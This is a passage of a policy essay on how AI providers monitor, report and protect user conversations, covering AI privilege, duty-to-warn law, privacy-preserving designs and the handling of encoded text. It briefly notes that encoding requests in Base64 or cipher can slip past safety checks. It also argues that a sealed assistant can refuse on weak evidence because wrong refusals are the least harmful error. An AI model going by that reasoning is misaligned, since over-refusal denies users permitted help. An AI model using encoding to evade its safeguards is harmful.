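| The provider has published its procedure | Required |
| The provider reports self-harm to crisis services instead of the police | Recommended |
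| The provider tells the user once the danger has passed | Recommended |

The exceptions cover, for example, someone who has obtained a weapon and scouted a location but hasn't mentioned a date. A human must first confirm that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. These conditions assume that a provider should use a conversation only to answer it unless it can justify doing more, a premise that Cheon and colleagues acknowledge is a normative choice. A reader who thinks of an assistant as a public service desk would ask for fewer conditions. The premise seems right to me to the extent that people use assistants as they would a diary or a doctor.

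### Confidentiality like a doctor's or lawyer's

Confidentiality forbids a doctor to reveal a patient's secrets, and privilege prevents a court from forcing the doctor to reveal them. Sam Altman told The Atlantic that society may decide there should be "some version of AI privilege", according to Altchek's *Sam Altman says society may decide we need AI-client privilege*. In 2025 Altman wrote that conversations with AI need the same level of protection as those with doctors and lawyers, and that OpenAI was asking policymakers for that protection.

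There is a strong case for protecting what people tell AI assistants. Society protects what patients say because they would otherwise hide their symptoms and go untreated. People now take symptoms, debts and legal troubles to an assistant, often because they can't afford a professional. Without protection, a poor defendant's questions to an assistant can become evidence, even though a richer defendant could ask a lawyer the same questions in confidence.

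American courts have begun to address this problem. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2026 that the former head of a bankrupt financial company could not keep his AI chats from prosecutors, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). On the same day, a judge in Michigan let a woman representing herself withhold her ChatGPT conversations about her case, treating them as her own legal preparation (*Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers*). Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, concludes that no privilege covers the provider's records and that protection for a person's own legal preparation remains unsettled.

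One reply is that doctors earn their privileges by accepting duties. KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) points out that doctors must act in the patient's interest, meet professional standards and obtain informed consent, and that none of these duties applies to a chatbot. A legislature could answer this objection by imposing such duties on AI providers in return for the protection.

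OpenAI also has an interest in the proposal. According to Christakis, the publishers suing it for copyright infringement have increased their demand to more than 100 million conversations. A privilege might let the company refuse, but it might also let a provider withhold evidence from a user's family after its product had done harm. To prevent this, the privilege should belong to the user, who could waive it, as a patient can.

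The woman in Florida who wrote to Claude about shooting up a sheriff's office is a hard case for confidentiality. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington pointed out in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) that a therapist's confidentiality also has limits when harm is pending. Altman's proposal has similar exceptions. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and people might review threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society such as a massive cyberattack. Even with doctor-like confidentiality, then, Anthropic could probably have reported messages that named a target and mentioned a new gun.

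The protection would matter more after the report. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge's approval for any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. The idea comes from a federal law that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients. The police could still visit the woman at once, and could use the chat as usual as evidence of a separate crime. This is the most valuable part of the case for AI privilege, because it allows a report that may save a life without making private writing a crime by default. Its weakness is that prosecutors sometimes use a threat charge to restrain a dangerous person, so the judge would have to decide quickly.

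### A maker's need to check its product

The argument for letting providers monitor their models' output is that they are responsible for it, and lawmakers increasingly want to enforce that responsibility. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University, wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. A bill described in EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* would make providers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had been careful. It would be unfair to make a company pay for its product's answers and also forbid it to check them.

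Privacy advocates can reply that a company can check a product without reading conversations linked to identified customers. It can test the model on invented requests, run classifiers that only block replies, and examine samples with the names removed.

A lawsuit against Google shows where those methods may fall short. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes a father's complaint that Google's Gemini formed a romantic relationship with his son, Jonathan Gavalas, and encouraged him to take his own life. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. If the complaint is accurate, much of the danger lay in the course of the relationship, and a system that kept no record of earlier exchanges could have missed it. A provider therefore has good grounds to record at least how often it has flagged an account, and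 to have a person review the account when the number is high.

The maker's argument justifies monitoring what the model writes, and what the user writes only as far as the provider needs it to judge the reply. A provider can therefore require a readable version of an answer that the model gives in cipher, but the argument doesn't justify studying a user's enciphered diary for signs of bad character, or reporting a user to the police when refusing the request would have kept the product from contributing to the harm.

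### The duty to warn

The third position concerns dangers that remain even if the assistant refuses to help. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The hospital's clinicians notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Lior counts 29 American states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that do neither.

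The reasoning is attractive when applied to a provider. If a company's reviewers have read a credible plan to kill someone, a phone call takes little effort and could save a life. Lior adds that a provider should find disclosure easier than a therapist does, because it owes its users less confidentiality. That is a poor argument for the duty, because users already complain about weak privacy law, and it can't also be a reason to take away more of their privacy.

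The Tyee's *Tumbler Ridge Tragedy AI Regulation Failure* (2026) argues that therapists know their patients and are trained to tell a violent fantasy from an intention. Lior notes that even therapists predict violence badly, and a provider has far more users than a therapist has patients. A legal duty would add to the existing pressure from lawsuits to flag too much. If the duty depends on what the provider knows, the provider may decide to look at less, although Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance.

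CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* uses the Tumbler Ridge shooting to argue against mandatory reports. The police already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her conversations. But this also supports making a report, because the police could have combined her conversations with what they already knew. The argument against mandatory reports is more convincing when applied to thousands of vague reports, which would take officers away from the few that matter.

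A duty copied from therapists might not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, even though the shooting led people to demand one. The Tarasoff ruling protects victims whom the therapist could reasonably identify, and it is unclear from the public record whether the shooter's conversations made any potential victim identifiable.

A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. New York University's Center on Tech Policy proposes one in a report summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*. Providers would have to publish and follow a policy on violent threats, and people would review referrals of credible, specific and imminent threats. Providers would keep their discretion over troubling conversations that were not clearly illegal. The duty would apply to a company whose own reviewers had found an imminent threat, but it would not require companies to monitor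 conversations generally.

### Designs that expose less

Some of these conflicts become smaller if the provider learns less in the first place.

Aggregate analysis shows how large numbers of people use an assistant without showing individual conversations. Anthropic described an early system, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. The system then drops groups with too few users and checks the rest for private information, and analysts see only the groups that remain.

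Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. It also revealed false positives, including harmless conversations about combat in Dungeons & Dragons. A similar analysis could supply the missing figures on how people use encoded text. Anthropic has since used Clio for regular reports on AI and work. In 2025 Google researchers proposed a successor, Urania, which adds random noise so that removing any one person's conversations would leave the results almost unchanged.

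In return, the provider can no longer see individuals. The rule that drops small groups protects a user who is the only one with a particular family cipher, but it also hides a lone attacker. To act on a discovery such as the spam network, the provider has to go back to particular accounts, which is a further intrusion and needs its own justification.

A provider that screens without storage checks a message and its reply, then erases both. It can still stop harmful answers, but it can't recognise a danger that develops over weeks or find out later whether a refusal was a mistake. It could recover some of this ability by keeping a count of flags and letting users submit their own copy of a conversation when they complain.

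Confidential computing goes further by running the assistant in sealed hardware designed so that the provider cannot read the data. It works roughly as follows:

1. The user's device asks the server what software it is running. A chip in the server replies with a signed fingerprint of that software.
2. The device compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions, and sends nothing if it doesn't match.
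3. The device encrypts the request so that only the sealed part of the server can decrypt it.
4. The sealed part decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the reply and erases its copies.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* applies this to requests that a phone sends to Apple's servers. Apple's rules allow the data to be used only for the user's request, bar even Apple's staff from seeing it, and forbid keeping copies in logs or for debugging. Google introduced a similar system in November 2025 and promised that "not even Google" could access the data, according to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google's *Private AI Compute* lists suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones among the system's uses.

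Meta already used its version, Private Processing, for features such as WhatsApp's message summaries. On 13 May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which lets users hold a whole conversation with Meta AI inside the sealed system. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, Meta contrasted it with other companies' incognito modes, which "can still see the questions coming in".

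Sealed hardware gives a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encryption. *AI Assistants* (de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues) explains that end-to-end encryption relies on mathematics and sound software, while sealed hardware also relies on the chip's design and manufacture. Researchers keep finding side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as a chip's timing. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) therefore considers sealed hardware inadequate for encrypted messengers but a substantial improvement on letting the provider read everything. For an ordinary assistant, the relevant comparison is with letting the provider read everything. Users still have to trust outside experts to verify the system, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) found that questions about verification remained open in August.

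| What the provider can do | Ordinary service | Screening without storage | Sealed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a harmful reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a check inside the seal |
| Notice a danger that grows over weeks | Yes | Only from counts | Only if the sealed system keeps some memory |
| Have a person check a flag | Yes | Only if the user supplies a copy | Only if the user supplies a copy |
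| Report a threat to the police | Yes | Not after erasing it | No |
| Give the conversation to a court | Yes | Not after erasing it | No |

### When the provider cannot read the conversation

If the woman in Florida had written the same words in a sealed chat, no reviewer could have read them and Anthropic could not have called the police. The only safeguards would have been the model, which could have urged her to put the gun out of reach and given her a crisis line, and a sealed classifier, which could have ended the chat. Christakis observes that this reopens the long dispute over encryption in a setting where the provider is itself a party to the conversation.

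Nobody can correct the model's mistakes in such a system either. If it misreads a cipher, no reviewer will compare its solution with the original. If the classifier keeps blocking a chemist, the company won't know unless she shares her conversations. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an assistant when even the company cannot see what users asked. Outsiders can partly do this by testing the same model and classifier with their own questions, but they can't find out how often real users encounter failures.

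A provider can compensate by making the sealed assistant stricter. A wrong refusal is the least harmful mistake, so the classifier can refuse on weaker evidence than would justify a report. The assistant can also slow down users who repeatedly try to get a forbidden answer, and the provider can leave the most dangerous abilities out of the sealed version. With these restrictions, a sealed service for adults is defensible. Paper diaries are also unmonitored, and an assistant is more dangerous than a diary mostly because of what it can write, which the provider can still control.

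If the provider let the classifier send the worst conversations outside the sealed environment, the objections to client-side scanning would apply again, and the provider could no longer truthfully tell users that nobody else can read what they write.

### What a provider may do with encoded text

A provider may automatically decode text in public encodings such as Base64 to run the check it would run on plain English. Otherwise anyone could avoid the check by encoding a request. The decoded copy, which may contain passwords, should exist only for the check. The provider should not search it for subjects it doesn't look for in ordinary text.

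Ciphers need a narrower rule. If the model deciphers a text to answer a request, the monitor may check the deciphered text, because the model is acting on it. If the user only wants a page of cipher formatted for printing, the provider has no need to decipher it, and the writer made an effort to keep it private.

A provider should not keep text longer just because it cannot decode it. Unreadable text can't have helped the model do harm, and hardly anyone who sends it has a bad purpose. Keeping it until a better model can break it would let the provider read private writing, such as enciphered diaries. Unreadable text should follow the same deletion rules as other text, unless a court orders otherwise or the conversation contains separate evidence of a serious threat.

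People should read encoded text only when its decoded meaning or the surrounding conversation would justify reading an ordinary message. The reviewer needs to know which decoded letters are uncertain.

### A note in a school bag

A mother finds a note in cipher in her fifteen-year-old daughter's school bag. She types it into an assistant and asks what it says. Each symbol stands for one letter, and the assistant works out everything except one symbol:

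`FRIDAY AFTER LUNCH ROOM NINE. ELLA HAS THE ?UNS. MR HALL WILL NEVER EXPECT IT.`

The missing letter appears nowhere else in the note, which leaves B, G, J, K, Q or Z. Only B and G make an English word, so Ella has either the buns or the guns, and a reader cannot tell which from the cipher.

A good model gives the mother both readings and explains that the letter is uncertain. It would be careless to choose "guns" because the last sentence sounds sinister, and then report a planned school shooting. There is no reason for screening to block a reply that gives both readings, since telling a parent what the note may say doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

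The provider's classifier flags the conversation because it may concern a shooting, with a date, a place and a named teacher. A second check starts from the original symbols and confirms that both readings fit. The harm would be serious and imminent, and it is likely enough to justify human review, but the note alone does not justify calling the police. The reviewer sees the note, both readings and the rest of the conversation, but not the mother's name.

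By then the mother has replied that Mr Hall retires on Friday and that her kitchen is covered in flour. The reviewer dismisses the flag. The provider deletes its safety copy and the classifier's score, and tells the mother that someone read the conversation and why. It doesn't ban her or tell Ella's parents or the school.

If the mother had replied that her husband's gun cabinet was open and two pistols were missing, the assistant should have told her to call the police immediately. The reviewer should also have referred the case to the police, sending the note with both readings, her messages about the guns, the assistant's replies and the details needed to find her. The police would not need her other conversations.

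### What users are owed

The mother in this example received notice after the review, which few users can expect now. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the six companies promised to tell users after referring them to the police. Five promised to generally tell users about government requests for their data, and Google and Meta said they would give delayed notice once an emergency had passed. They could do the same for referrals they make themselves.

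Users also need advance notice they can understand. Only OpenAI's documents said that people decide whether to make a referral, and none of the companies published the specific facts that determine whether one is made. OpenAI's safety notice describes reports about imminent harm to others, while its privacy policy also allows sharing data with governments to protect property. Neither document says which prevails, but OpenAI could settle that by adding one sentence.

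OpenAI argues that its terms give users enough notice. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the user had agreed to terms saying that third parties might receive her prompts. Two other users have since sued over outside contractors reading chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Whatever the courts decide, a clause that hardly anyone reads doesn't prepare users for a stranger reading what they write. A short explanation before the first conversation would prepare them better.

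A provider that refuses, bans or reports a user should also give her a reason specific enough to answer, not just "You broke our rules." If the decision depended on encoded text, the provider should show her its decoding, since a single wrong letter may have caused the decision. The provider can withhold details that would help someone get past its safeguards, and can delay telling her about a report while doing so would endanger somebody or obstruct an investigation. If it delays, it should record why and set a date to reconsider.

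An appeal should go to a person who took no part in the first decision and can examine the original text. The user should be able to add context, such as a doctor's request for a photograph. During the appeal, she should be able to download her own files unless they are illegal. If she wins, the provider should restore the account and correct any report it has sent to the police.

When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the provider should delete the score, any decoded version and the copy it kept for safety. Otherwise an old mistake could make the next harmless message look suspicious. The friend whose letter a user pasted in should also be able to ask for its deletion, but she will seldom know that the provider has it, so short storage periods protect her better.
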